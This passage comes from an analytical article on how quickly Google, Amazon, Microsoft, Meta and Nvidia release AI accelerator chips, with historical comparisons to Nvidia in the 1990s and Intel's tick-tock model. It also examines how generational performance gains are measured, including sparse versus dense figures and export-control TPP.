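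In 2026 Google announced four TPU systems but only two chip designs, all in one generation, and it doesn't claim to have designed four chips in a year. ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026) quotes the company as saying that designing a chip is a "multi-year process", whereas a system is the computing, networking and storage that engineers put together around the chip. According to The Tribune's *Google expands eighth-generation hardware lineup with TPU 8tx and 8i Max*, Google says it can deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years" because it treats TPUs as building blocks.

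Google had already announced two chip designs in one year in 2023, when it introduced the lower-cost v5e and the higher-performance v5p within four months of each other. The fourth generation also had a separate inference chip, the v4i, which Google used internally. In 2026, unlike before, Google announced both chips on the same day and explicitly divided them between training and inference. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Google had previously alternated, very roughly, between designs optimised for training and designs optimised for inference.

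This shortens the release interval only if customers wait less time for a better chip for the same job. Otherwise, it just widens the range. The v5p didn't replace the v5e, and the 8i doesn't replace the 8t. Following one job through the generations avoids treating such chips as successors. The largest training runs are the easiest job to follow, because only some TPUs come in very big pods. The v4 pod had 4,096 chips, the v5p pod 8,960, the Ironwood pod 9,216 and the 8t pod 9,600, while v5e and Trillium pods had only 256.

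For that job, the intervals between announcements shortened steadily, from 31 months (v4 to v5p) to 16 (v5p to Ironwood) and then 12 (Ironwood to 8t). The intervals between general availability dates lengthened, from about 18 months (v4 to v5p) to about 23 (v5p to Ironwood). The 23-month interval is close to Peddie's two-year cadence and may be the source of that idea. If the 8t becomes generally available by the end of December, the next interval will be nine months or less.

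Google has so far mostly widened its range of chips. Whether its releases are really accelerating depends on the 8t and 8i both arriving this year and, more importantly, on both getting successors in 2027. If Google went back to alternating between training and inference chips, new designs for each purpose would again come about two years apart, however many systems it released in between.

### Amazon's Trainium

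The dates below for Amazon and Microsoft do not cover releases after January 2026. "In use" means general availability for Amazon and deployment in a data centre for Microsoft.

| Chip | First presented | In use | TSMC process node | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium | Dec 2020 | Oct 2022 | 7 nm class | Training |
| Trainium2 | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | 5 nm class | Training and inference |
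| Trainium3 | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | 3 nm class | Training and inference |
| Trainium4 | Dec 2025 | No date given | – | – |
| Maia 100 | Nov 2023 | Early 2024 (planned) | 5 nm class | Training and inference |
| Maia 200 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 3 nm class | Inference |

Amazon usually presents its chips at re:Invent, the conference its cloud division holds around the start of December. It announced Trainium2 three years after the first Trainium, and the two chips became generally available to rent 26 months apart. Trainium3 followed Trainium2 by 12 months on both measures, less than half the previous interval.

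However, this is only one short interval, and a general availability date does not indicate volume. A chip that becomes available in December will be used mostly in the following year. Amazon gave no date for Trainium4 when it previewed the chip at re:Invent 2025. To stay on a yearly schedule, it would have to make the chip generally available by about December 2026.

Amazon's announcements are ambiguous in the same way as Nvidia's roadmap entries. Constellation Research wrote in November 2025 that Amazon would announce Trainium3 the following month, although Amazon had already presented it a year earlier. Either date can reasonably be used, so the interval from Trainium2's launch in late 2023 to Trainium3 is either one year or two.

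Google has split its TPUs by purpose, but Amazon has moved towards using one chip family for both training and inference. It began with Inferentia, an inference chip that customers could rent from December 2019, and followed it in April 2023 with Inferentia2, which used the same kind of compute core as the first Trainium. With Trainium2, it began to promote the training line for inference as well. Counting Inferentia and Trainium together would therefore make Amazon's early releases look closer together and hide some of the recent acceleration, whereas counting every TPU product exaggerates Google's acceleration.

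Amazon designed the first Trainium for training and built a very large Trainium cluster, Project Rainier, for Anthropic. ServeTheHome is therefore wrong about Amazon when it describes Google as the only large cloud company that makes its own training hardware, with the others relying on bought chips.

### Microsoft's Maia and its delay

Microsoft has released two generations of Maia chips. It announced the Maia 100 in November 2023 and said the chip would start to reach its data centres early the next year. It announced the Maia 200 in January 2026 and said the chip was already running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. The announcements were 26 months apart, and the deployments were about two years apart.

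The Information reported in June 2025 that mass production of Microsoft's second chip, then code-named Braga, had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 into 2026. It attributed the delay to late design changes, some of them to add features OpenAI had requested, and to a staff shortage and high turnover. Without the delay, the interval between Microsoft's first and second chips would have been roughly 20 months.

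A month later The Information reported that Microsoft was considering an intermediate chip for 2027 that would link at least two Braga chips. Google took the same approach with the 8i Max. Microsoft could then release a new product without designing another compute die, so releasing it about a year after the Maia 200 wouldn't mean that Microsoft had halved the time it takes to design a chip.

Microsoft has delivered only two generations of chips, so there is no earlier release interval to compare with the one between them. Its record up to January 2026 contains no evidence of a faster schedule.

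### Meta's six-month plan

Meta has the most ambitious release plan. In May 2023 it announced its first MTIA chip, a 7-nanometre design for running the models that choose posts and advertisements. A 5-nanometre successor followed in April 2024. In March 2026 Meta announced four more generations at once.

| Chip | Main purpose | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | In production |
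| MTIA 400 | Inference for generative models | Past laboratory tests, on its way to data centres |
| MTIA 450 | Inference for generative models | Planned for 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Inference for generative models | Planned for 2027 |

Meta says that the industry usually launches a new AI chip every one to two years and that Meta can release one "every six months or less". It also describes developing and deploying four generations within two years, but the MTIA 300 was already in production at the time. That left three chips for those two years, or one every eight months on average. To meet a six-month interval counted from March 2026, Meta would need to have the MTIA 500 in production by about September 2027.

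Meta announced all four chips on the same day, so its plan can only be judged by when each chip enters production. By March 2026, Meta had confirmed production of only one of the four, the MTIA 300. Meta also says that it has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but that figure can't be used to date the new ones. It covers the whole family and describes chips doing inference, so many of them must belong to the two earlier generations.

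Meta's method relies on changing only part of the system at a time. Chiplets let it redesign one part of a package and keep the rest. The MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, the 400 has two and the 500 is to have four smaller ones. The MTIA 450 is closer to a refresh than to a new architecture, although Meta calls all four chips generations. It doubles the memory bandwidth of the 400 and adds support for number formats suited to inference.

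Meta extends this approach beyond the package by using the same chassis, rack and network for the MTIA 400, 450 and 500, which should spare it the kind of trouble Nvidia had with Blackwell's racks. Most of the risk fell on the 400 because it was the first chip in the shared rack. If its deployment went smoothly, the 450 and 500 should be easier to deploy, though they will still need enough wafers and HBM.

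### Chips built mainly for their owner

These four companies can design chips for work they already know, while a company that sells chips on the open market has to please many buyers. Vahdat explains that Google sized the 8i's fast on-chip memory to fit its reasoning models' KV cache, the stored results that a model reuses each time it produces another word. Meta likewise optimised the MTIA 450 and 500 first for generative inference. The company argues that chips designed for the heaviest training work are often less cost-effective for running a finished model.

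Google still has to guess what its future models will need, even though it knows the workload. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports Vahdat as saying that Google had been working on the 8t and 8i for two years. Work on them would therefore have begun around the time Google announced Trillium, before Ironwood was public. Google had to decide in 2024 what its models would need in 2026. Nvidia has to plan ahead in much the same way, but Google has the advantage of employing the people who design those models.

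Outside design partners also make it easier to run projects in parallel. Broadcom had been Google's only partner on TPUs since 2015, but Google added MediaTek for the eighth generation. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom handles the 8t and MediaTek the 8i. That would let two teams finish in the same year without either working faster. Google also has a financial motive, since a Bank of America analyst estimated that using both suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30% compared with relying on Broadcom alone. According to heise, Google is also negotiating with Marvell, another chip designer, over further variants. Meta works with Broadcom too, while Amazon does much of its design at Annapurna Labs, which it bought in 2015.

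Old software is less of a burden when the chip's owner controls most of the code. In March 2019 Google ended Cloud TPU support for two versions of TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, that had come out only the year before. A company whose customers have years of their own code can't drop old versions so easily. Meta also reduces the work of moving to a new chip by building MTIA around widely used tools such as PyTorch, so its engineers don't have to learn a new way of writing models.

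A late chip also does less harm to these companies than to Nvidia. If an MTIA generation is delayed, Meta can buy or rent other chips, and it describes its own as one part of a portfolio. It has signed a multi-year deal to rent Google's TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a delay may never become public, because no outside buyer is waiting for the chip. Roadmaps for in-house chips therefore deserve more caution than those of Nvidia, whose customers and investors notice late shipments within a quarter.

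Google is gradually losing some of these freedoms. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, and some of them now install TPUs in their own data centres. These customers want support for PyTorch and proof that nobody else can read their data, and they may want a system in a size Google doesn't need. The 8tx exists because of such customers. The wider the range of TPUs becomes, the more Google's release schedule will resemble that of a company selling chips on the market. It will release more products each year, and the number of releases will be a less useful measure of hardware progress.

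### Which intervals have shortened

Amazon's interval between delivered chips has shortened most clearly, from 26 months to 12 when measured by general availability. Google also delivers chips more often than it did between the v3 and v4, but that improvement came earlier and has since stalled, with intervals of 13, 13 and 15 months for the last three generations to become available. The further acceleration Peddie describes depends on chips that outside customers could not yet freely rent in mid-November.

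Microsoft released its only two generations about two years apart. Meta plans to release chips at six-month intervals, but only the first of its four new chips was confirmed in production by March 2026. If the MTIA 400, 450 and 500 all arrive on time, Meta will have by far the shortest interval of the four companies, though at least one of those steps will be closer to a memory upgrade than to a new design.

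As Amazon sped up its Trainium releases, it also moved each new chip to a newer manufacturing process, from 7 to 5 to 3 nanometres. Nvidia, by contrast, released two new architectures and two refreshes within the 5-nanometre class. Trainium therefore shows that a company can shorten its release interval while TSMC keeps supplying better transistors, but it is unclear whether Amazon could keep up the pace without moving to new processes.

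## How companies release chips faster than they design them

A company can release a new accelerator every year even if each one takes three years to design. It needs three teams that start twelve months apart. The table below assumes that each team spends its first year on the architecture, and every date falls at the start of the year shown.

| Chip | Team | Work starts | Architecture complete | Ships |
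|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
| B | 2 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| C | 3 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| D | 1 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 7 |

From year 4, customers get a new chip every year, although no team works faster than it would alone. By Little's law, halving the time between releases doubles the number of teams needed and the yearly cost of design, while the cost of designing each chip stays the same.

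The drawback is that engineers can't base a chip on how customers use the one before it. Team 2 finishes the architecture of chip B a year before chip A ships, and team 3 finishes that of chip C just before A ships. Chip D, which ships three years after A, is the first whose architects can study how A performs in customers' data centres. If A has a weakness that appears only in real use, B and C will probably have it too. Their teams could still change the design, but late changes cause delays, as Microsoft reportedly found with its second Maia chip.

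Engineers learn some things sooner because they test the first manufactured chips well before customers receive any. In Rubin's case, about a year passed between the fab and the first production shipments. Test results from A could therefore reach team 3 while it is still working on the architecture of C. Staggering the teams also doesn't slow learning. A single team would learn from every chip before designing the next, but it would release only one every three years, so a lesson would take just as long to reach customers.

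Nvidia's public dates show this overlap. In August 2025, the B300 had just begun shipping, Rubin was in the fab, and the roadmap already listed Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) gives only a total for research and development staff, 31,000 of about 42,000 employees. But Blackwell's delay suggests that separate groups work on successive chips. The B200 shipped two quarters late, yet the B300 followed seven months after it and Rubin stayed on schedule. If one team had designed all three in turn, the B300 and Rubin would probably have been delayed too.

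### Changing less in each release

Refreshes reduce the number of teams a company needs to release a chip every year. Suppose a new architecture takes three years and a refresh takes one. If every release were a new architecture, the company would have three projects in progress at any time. If it alternates between new architectures and refreshes, it has an average of one and a half architecture projects and half a refresh project in progress, or two in total.

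Companies also reuse parts of a design. Meta does this with chiplets, and Nvidia plans to reuse Rubin's GPU dies in Rubin Ultra. A yearly platform also doesn't need a new version of every chip, and Nvidia keeps its CPUs for longer than its GPUs. When Huang announced the "one-year rhythm" in 2024, he promised new CPUs, GPUs, network cards and switches. But Mujtaba's table in *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap* pairs the Grace CPU with Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, and the Vera CPU with Rubin and Rubin Ultra. The next CPU, Rosa, is due with Feynman in 2028.

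Keeping the same rack also saves work, and Nvidia now spreads the work of developing Oberon over more products than GPUs. The Next Platform reports that one Oberon configuration can hold either 256 Vera processors or 256 Groq accelerators. However, keeping Oberon limits how many GPUs Nvidia can link inside one rack until Kyber is ready.

### What yearly releases cost

Nvidia's research and development spending has more than doubled in two years. The figures below come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, a compilation of the company's filings.

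| Fiscal year, ending in January | Research and development | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $8.7 billion | $60.9 billion | 14.2% |
| 2025 | $12.9 billion | $130.5 billion | 9.9% |
| 2026 | $18.5 billion | $215.9 billion | 8.6% |

Nvidia's development spending has continued to grow, reaching $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. That was 58% more than a year earlier but only 7.7% of revenue. Sales have grown faster than development costs, so the faster schedule has become easier for Nvidia to afford. A company with a fraction of Nvidia's sales would find it much harder to pay for the same number of parallel projects.

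These sums also cover software, gaming chips and much else, so they don't give the cost of the yearly schedule alone. Part of the money pays for computing. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* lists $27 billion of multi-year agreements to rent cloud services, mainly to support research and development.

Designing the chips themselves seems to account for a fairly small part of what Nvidia spends. Nvidia counted six different chips in the Rubin platform in August 2025, and Groq's accelerator brings the total to at least seven. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a new leading-edge chip at $400 million. At that rate, seven designs would cost roughly $2.8 billion, or about 15% of Nvidia's research and development spending in fiscal 2026. Some of the seven probably cost less to design than the GPU, which may well cost more than $400 million.

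Each tape-out also needs a set of masks. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but outside estimates for the newest nodes are generally in the tens of millions of dollars per set. Delays cost Nvidia far more, because one like Blackwell's holds up billions of dollars of sales each quarter.

Frequent releases also make it riskier to order parts. Nvidia says it has had to wait more than 12 months for some supplies. With a new generation every year, it may have to order parts for the next one before it knows how well the current one will sell, and it can't cancel many of these orders. By January 2026 its supply-related commitments had reached $95.2 billion, about one and a half times the $62.5 billion cost of everything it sold in the previous year.

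If demand disappears, the losses can be large. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 because the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. A chip generation that became obsolete early could also leave Nvidia with unsold stock.

Nvidia lists several such dangers in its annual report. Customers may delay buying when they expect a better chip soon, their data centres may not be ready for it, and rushed products may have more defects. Companies have to disclose such risks to investors, so some of those listed may not have caused serious harm. At least one did in mid-2024, when Nvidia wrote off low-yielding Blackwell material and its profit margin fell. Delayed purchases have mattered less lately because demand has far exceeded supply.

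### Schedules that chip designers don't control

TSMC introduces a major new process node much less often than Nvidia releases a GPU. It began volume production of its 7-nanometre class in 2018, 5-nanometre in 2020, 3-nanometre at the end of 2022 and 2-nanometre at the end of 2025. The average gap is about two and a half years, and the A14 node should follow in 2028. A company that releases a chip every year will therefore release two or three for each major node. At least half of its launches must rely on a better design, a minor variant of the process, or improvements in other parts.

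Memory has recently improved more often than the manufacturing process. Nvidia used HBM3 in the H100 (2022), HBM3E in the H200 (2024) and Blackwell, and HBM4 in Rubin (2026), and it plans to use HBM4E in Rubin Ultra (2027). These frequent improvements make memory useful for refreshes such as the H200, but they make Nvidia dependent on SK hynix, Micron and Samsung. In 2026 Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership with SK hynix on the next generations of memory, which should give it some influence over which memory arrives and when.

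Packaging can also limit how quickly Nvidia releases chips. Nvidia relies on CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting compute dies and HBM side by side on a shared base. The release of Rubin Ultra depends on TSMC being able to assemble its larger package reliably and in large numbers. Reusing Rubin's dies doesn't make that package easier to assemble.

Data centres change even more slowly. NVIDIA calls the expansion of energy capacity "a complex, multi-year process", so with yearly releases, two or three generations of chips may come out between planning a site and opening it. Builders have to decide how much power and cooling each rack will get before they can buy its chips.

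### Nvidia's six-month cycle in the 1990s

Nvidia once had a much faster schedule. In the late 1990s it made graphics chips for PCs, and its customers released new machines and graphics cards as often as twice a year, in spring and autumn. Before going public, Nvidia warned investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998) that it had only a limited time to get a chip into each round of designs. If a chip was late, or slower than rival chips at that point, Nvidia could lose half a year of sales.

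Huang's answer was a plan called "Three Teams, Two Seasons", according to Shortform's *PDF Summary* of *The Nvidia Way*, Tae Kim's history of the company. If three teams take turns releasing a chip every six months, each team has 18 months to develop its chip. Nvidia had already worked faster than that when it was close to bankruptcy. According to Shortform, it developed the RIVA 128, which shipped in 1997, in nine months instead of the usual two years.

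The launch dates below come from NVIDIA's own timeline.

| Launched | Chip | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | RIVA 128ZX | Refresh |
| March 1998 | RIVA TNT | New architecture |
| May 1999 | RIVA TNT2 | Refresh |
| August 1999 | GeForce 256 | New architecture |
| August 2000 | GeForce2 Ultra | Refresh |
| February 2001 | GeForce3 | New architecture |

Counting the original GeForce2 (April 2000), Nvidia launched seven chips in 36 months, or one every six months on average, though the gaps ranged from one month to 14. New architectures came 17 and 18 months apart, about as long as each of three teams would have had for a design. The six-month cycle was therefore structured much like Nvidia's yearly schedule today, with refreshes released between new architectures.

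Those refreshes benefited from rapid progress in manufacturing. TechSpot describes the TNT2 as a version of the TNT made on a smaller process, which let Nvidia raise the clock speed from 90 to 125 megahertz, a gain of 39%. Nvidia can no longer count on a similar boost for each refresh. It made the B200 and B300, for example, on the same process.

Software also helped Nvidia release chips on schedule, as David Rosenthal, an early Nvidia engineer, explains in *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology* (DSHR's Blog, 2025). Programs called functions by name instead of controlling the chip's circuits directly, and a software layer, the resource manager, routed each call to either a circuit or a piece of code. If a feature was missing or broken in a new chip, Nvidia could imitate it in software and ship on time, though the feature would run more slowly. A rival would have had to delay the chip. Rosenthal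 helped invent this system, so he isn't neutral, but Kim quotes two Nvidia executives who also credit it with faster releases. CUDA, the software that customers now use to program Nvidia's GPUs, likewise lets them keep most of their code when the hardware changes.

The release cycle lengthened after 2001. The GeForce4 came a year after the GeForce3, and the GeForce FX, announced in November 2002, didn't reach buyers until early 2003. The most likely reason is that the chips had become much harder to design. In its 1998 filing, Nvidia compared the complexity of a 3D graphics processor to that of Intel's Pentium, which had about three million transistors. The GeForce3 had 57 million. Nvidia also had one fewer rival after 3dfx, which had dominated the market in 1998, collapsed and sold its assets to Nvidia by the end of 2000 (Salon, 2002). But reduced competition can't fully explain the longer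 cycle, because ATI remained a strong rival.

If chips take longer to design, a company has to add teams or release chips less often. Three teams that need 18 months per chip can release one every six months, but if they need 36 months, they can release only one a year. Nvidia's growth has allowed it to pay for far more engineers, which is probably why it can keep a yearly schedule even though its chips are much more complex than before.

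### Intel's tick-tock

Intel kept a yearly schedule in a different way. From 2007 it alternated between two kinds of release, as MacSurfer's *Intel retires “tick-tock” development model, extending the life of each process* describes. A "tick" moved an existing processor design to a new manufacturing process, and a "tock" introduced a new design on a process that Intel's factories already used. Engineers therefore did not have to deal with a new design and a new process at once, and customers could expect something new each year.

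This only worked if a new process was ready every two years. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors in 2015 that the 22- and 14-nanometre processes had each taken about two and a half years, eWeek reports. Intel also admitted in mid-2015 that 10-nanometre production wouldn't start at the end of that year as planned, according to Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Officially Kills Tick-Tock*. It decided to add a third 14-nanometre generation, Kaby Lake. Krzanich said customers cared as much about a predictable schedule as about innovation, and he still hoped to return to a two-year cycle.

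Intel gave up that hope within months. In its *Form 10-K* for 2015, Intel said it would use its 14- and 10-nanometre processes for longer "while meeting the yearly market cadence for product introductions". *Intel's 'Tick-Tock' Seemingly Dead, Becomes 'Process-Architecture-Optimization'* (Cutress, 2016) describes the new three-part cycle of a new process, a new architecture and then an improved version of the same design. The added third step let Intel keep launching products every year while using each process for longer.

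Intel fell behind even on the slower cycle. It didn't ship 10-nanometre processors in large numbers until 2019, and it was still launching new desktop processors on 14 nanometres in 2021. Intel had designed its next architecture for the 10-nanometre process, so the manufacturing delay held up the architecture too. A company can keep to a fixed schedule more easily if a late process doesn't also delay its next design.

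Nvidia has so far been more careful than Intel about depending on new processes. It planned its refreshes in advance, whereas Intel added Kaby Lake because a process was late. Nvidia also introduced Blackwell without waiting for a new class of process. When it does move to a new node, it has left time for delays. Rubin, which uses a 3-nanometre-class process, began shipping more than three and a half years after TSMC started volume production of that class, so a one-year delay at TSMC needn't have delayed Rubin. If Feynman uses a 2-nanometre process in 2028, the margin will be between two and three years. A newer process would leave a smaller margin, and a problem in TSMC's fabs would be more likely to delay Nvidia's release.

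## What counts as a gain from one generation to the next

Nvidia's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 per package, but only about 1.3 times as fast per unit area of silicon. The table below shows the gain in several units. The first five rows compare peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so none of their gain comes from a change of number format. The last row comes from a training benchmark.

| Unit | Gain from H100 to B200 | Matters most when this is scarce |
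|---|---|---|
| Package | 2.5 times | Places to install chips |
| Area of compute silicon | About 1.3 times | Wafers |
| Watt of maximum chip power | 1.5 times | Electricity |
| Dollar of purchase price | 1.8 times | Money |
| Group of GPUs on fast links | 23 times | Room for very large models |
| Training work per package | 2 to 2.2 times | Time |

Companies usually advertise speed per package, which is the easiest figure to raise. The H100 has one compute die and the B200 has two. Nvidia describes the B200's dies as "reticle-limited", meaning about as big as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, an unofficial technical commentary, puts that limit at roughly 800 square millimetres. Nvidia could have used the silicon in one B200 to make two H100s, with twice the speed of one. While wafers are sold out, only the B200's 26% speed advantage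 over two H100s adds to the total supply of 8-bit computing power.

Speed per watt determines how much computing a data centre can do with a fixed electricity supply. Vahdat calls power "a binding constraint" for today's data centres, in addition to chip supply.

Speed per dollar depends on the seller's pricing as well as the engineering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, the same chip gave buyers 25% more performance per dollar in 2025 than in 2023. Comparisons between companies are harder. Epoch AI puts the performance per dollar of Google's Trillium chip at 5.9 times the H100's, but some of that difference is Nvidia's profit margin, because the comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for Trillium and what customers pay Nvidia for the H100.

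The 23-fold gain compares a server of eight linked H100s with a rack of 72 linked B200s. Most of it comes from having nine times as many GPUs. The gain matters for a model too big for eight GPUs, but it is a poor measure of how much the chip itself improved.

### Specifications from the A100 to Rubin

The figures below are Nvidia's, except for the die areas from the B200 onwards, which are estimates based on the reticle limit. The A100 is the 80-gigabyte version, and the B200 is the faster version sold in the GB200.

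| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (BF16), petaflops | 0.312 | 0.989 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed (FP8), petaflops | – | 1.979 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed (NVFP4), petaflops | – | – | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compute die area, mm² | 826 | 814 | About 1,600 | About 1,600 | About 1,600 |
| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
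| Maximum power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | Not published |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |

All these speeds are dense, meaning the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also publishes sparse speeds, which apply when the chip can skip two of every four values because they are zero or close to it. Comparing a new chip's sparse speed with an older chip's dense speed exaggerates progress. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that Rubin has five times the inference performance of Blackwell, based on 50 petaflops for Rubin and 10 for Blackwell. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* labels the 50 as sparse, while the 10 is dense. The gain from the B200 to Rubin is 3.5 times if both figures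 are dense and 2.5 times if both are sparse.

Nvidia has an argument for using the sparse figure. Earlier chips needed models with zeros in the right places, whereas Rubin can choose which values to skip as it runs. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Nvidia claims that most models need no changes or further training to use this. If that is true, customers will get closer to Rubin's sparse speed than they did to Blackwell's. They still won't reach it throughout a calculation, because some steps remain dense. In the method Nvidia recommends for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, only the second of the two large multiplications is sparse.

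Official specifications can also change. Nvidia was still advertising 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for Rubin in July 2026 but later lowered the figure to 19.2, which reduces the gain over Blackwell from about 2.8 times to 2.4. SemiAnalysis had predicted that the first shipments would be closer to 20, because memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia wanted.

### Where each gain came from

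The gain in a chip's fastest format can be split into four factors:

gain = more silicon × more power per die × fewer bits × remainder

"More silicon" is the change in the number of compute dies, since the dies in the table are all about the same size. "Fewer bits" is the change in how many times faster the fastest format is than 16-bit arithmetic. From the H100 to the B200 this factor is 2, because 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit on the H100, and 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit on the B200. The remainder is the change in 16-bit speed per watt, which includes both better transistors and better architecture.

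| Step | Gain in fastest format | More silicon | More power per die | Fewer bits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| H100 to B200 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 2.0 | 1.47 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| B300 to Rubin | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.46 | 1.0–1.2 |

This calculation assumes that speed rises in proportion to power. But power rises faster than speed when designers raise the clock rate, so the table probably overstates how much of the gain comes from power and understates the remainder.

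None of the H100's gain over the A100 came from extra silicon. The H100 used 75% more power and added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic (the A100 could handle 8-bit integers). Accounting for both changes leaves a factor of 1.8, the largest remainder in the table. The H100 also moved from the 7-nanometre to the 5-nanometre class.

From the H100 to the B200, the second die and the 4-bit format account for a factor of four of the fivefold gain. The rest is a 26% gain per die. The number of transistors per die rose by 30%, from 80 billion to 104 billion, so the B200 has slightly less 16-bit speed per transistor than the H100. Transistors also have other uses, such as holding data and linking the two dies, but the comparison suggests that the new architecture did little to speed up ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

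The B300 is no faster than the B200 in 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and it can draw 200 watts more. At maximum power, its 8-bit floating-point speed per watt is about 14% lower. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that Nvidia gained the extra 4-bit speed by reducing speed in other formats. Speed in 8-bit integers fell from 4.5 petaops to 0.3, and 64-bit performance, which scientific simulations need, also dropped. But the B300 has 50% more memory, and its units for calculating exponentials, which can slow attention when the input is long, are twice as fast.

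Rubin's factors are less certain because Nvidia hasn't published how much power the GPU uses. The ranges in the table use figures from AgentWiki, an unofficial and not very reliable source, which gives about 1.8 kilowatts for one setting and 2.3 kilowatts for another. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU including its share of the processors, networking and cooling, so the estimates are at least possible.

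Rubin's gain over the B300 also varies widely by format. The chip is 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, 3.5 times in 8-bit and 2.3 times in 4-bit. Using 8-bit arithmetic as the baseline would raise the remainder from 1.0–1.2 to 2.1–2.7. The commentary on valley.town helps explain the difference by splitting Rubin's 4-bit gain of 3.5 times over the GB200 into 1.4 times as many of the GPU's basic processing blocks, matrix units twice as wide and a clock 1.25 times as fast. The extra blocks and faster clock alone would give a factor of 1.75, slightly more than the 16-bit gain, so the wider matrix units seem to help only the smaller formats.

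The table also leaves out some of Rubin's silicon, the separate chiplets that SemiAnalysis describes for the links to the CPU and to other GPUs. Moving these links off the compute dies makes room for more arithmetic units, but Rubin gains somewhat less per area of total silicon than per area of compute die. Rubin also benefits from 3-nanometre-class transistors.

### Total Processing Performance

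Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a way to compare chips that use different number formats. It comes from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per value

The 2 is there because datasheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so TPP is the dense teraflops on a datasheet multiplied by the number of bits. An A100 does 312 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800 at which the strictest controls apply to data-centre chips.

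| | 16-bit TPP | 8-bit TPP | 4-bit TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, which leaves TPP unchanged, as in the B200's row. An extra boost to one format still raises the TPP for that format. A chip's overall TPP is the highest of its values, so the B300 scores 60,000 even though it is no faster than the B200 at 16 or 8 bits.

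This matters for Epoch AI's price-performance figures, which use TPP. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI put the GB200 at 1.76 times an H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 at 2.33 times, a 1.32-fold increase from the GB200 to the GB300. TPP rose 1.5-fold between the two, which implies that the price per GPU rose by about 13%.

The whole rise comes from the 4-bit format. Both products have an 8-bit TPP of 40,000, so by that measure the GB300's higher price makes it about 12% worse per dollar than the GB200. It would then be 1.55 times as good per dollar as an H100, instead of 2.33 times. A customer training a model in 8-bit arithmetic would have had no reason to pay more for the GB300's speed, though its larger memory might still have been worth the money. Memory capacity per dollar also rose by 32%.

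The gain is useful to customers who can use 4-bit arithmetic. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which lets very short numbers cover a wider range. Storage comes to about 4.5 bits per value. Nvidia says accuracy is often within about 1% of FP8's. Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to smaller formats, so a figure based on 4-bit speed may reflect the GB300's usefulness more accurately as more software adopts NVFP4.

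### Google's and Meta's comparisons

Google says that a pod of TPU 8t chips has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod. The figures are 121 and 42.5 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), a ratio of 2.85. Vahdat's announcement doesn't give the number format, but *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists 12.6 petaflops per chip in 4-bit arithmetic, which comes to 121 exaflops for 9,600 chips. Ironwood's 42.5 exaflops are in 8-bit arithmetic, or 4.6 petaflops for each of its 9,216 chips.

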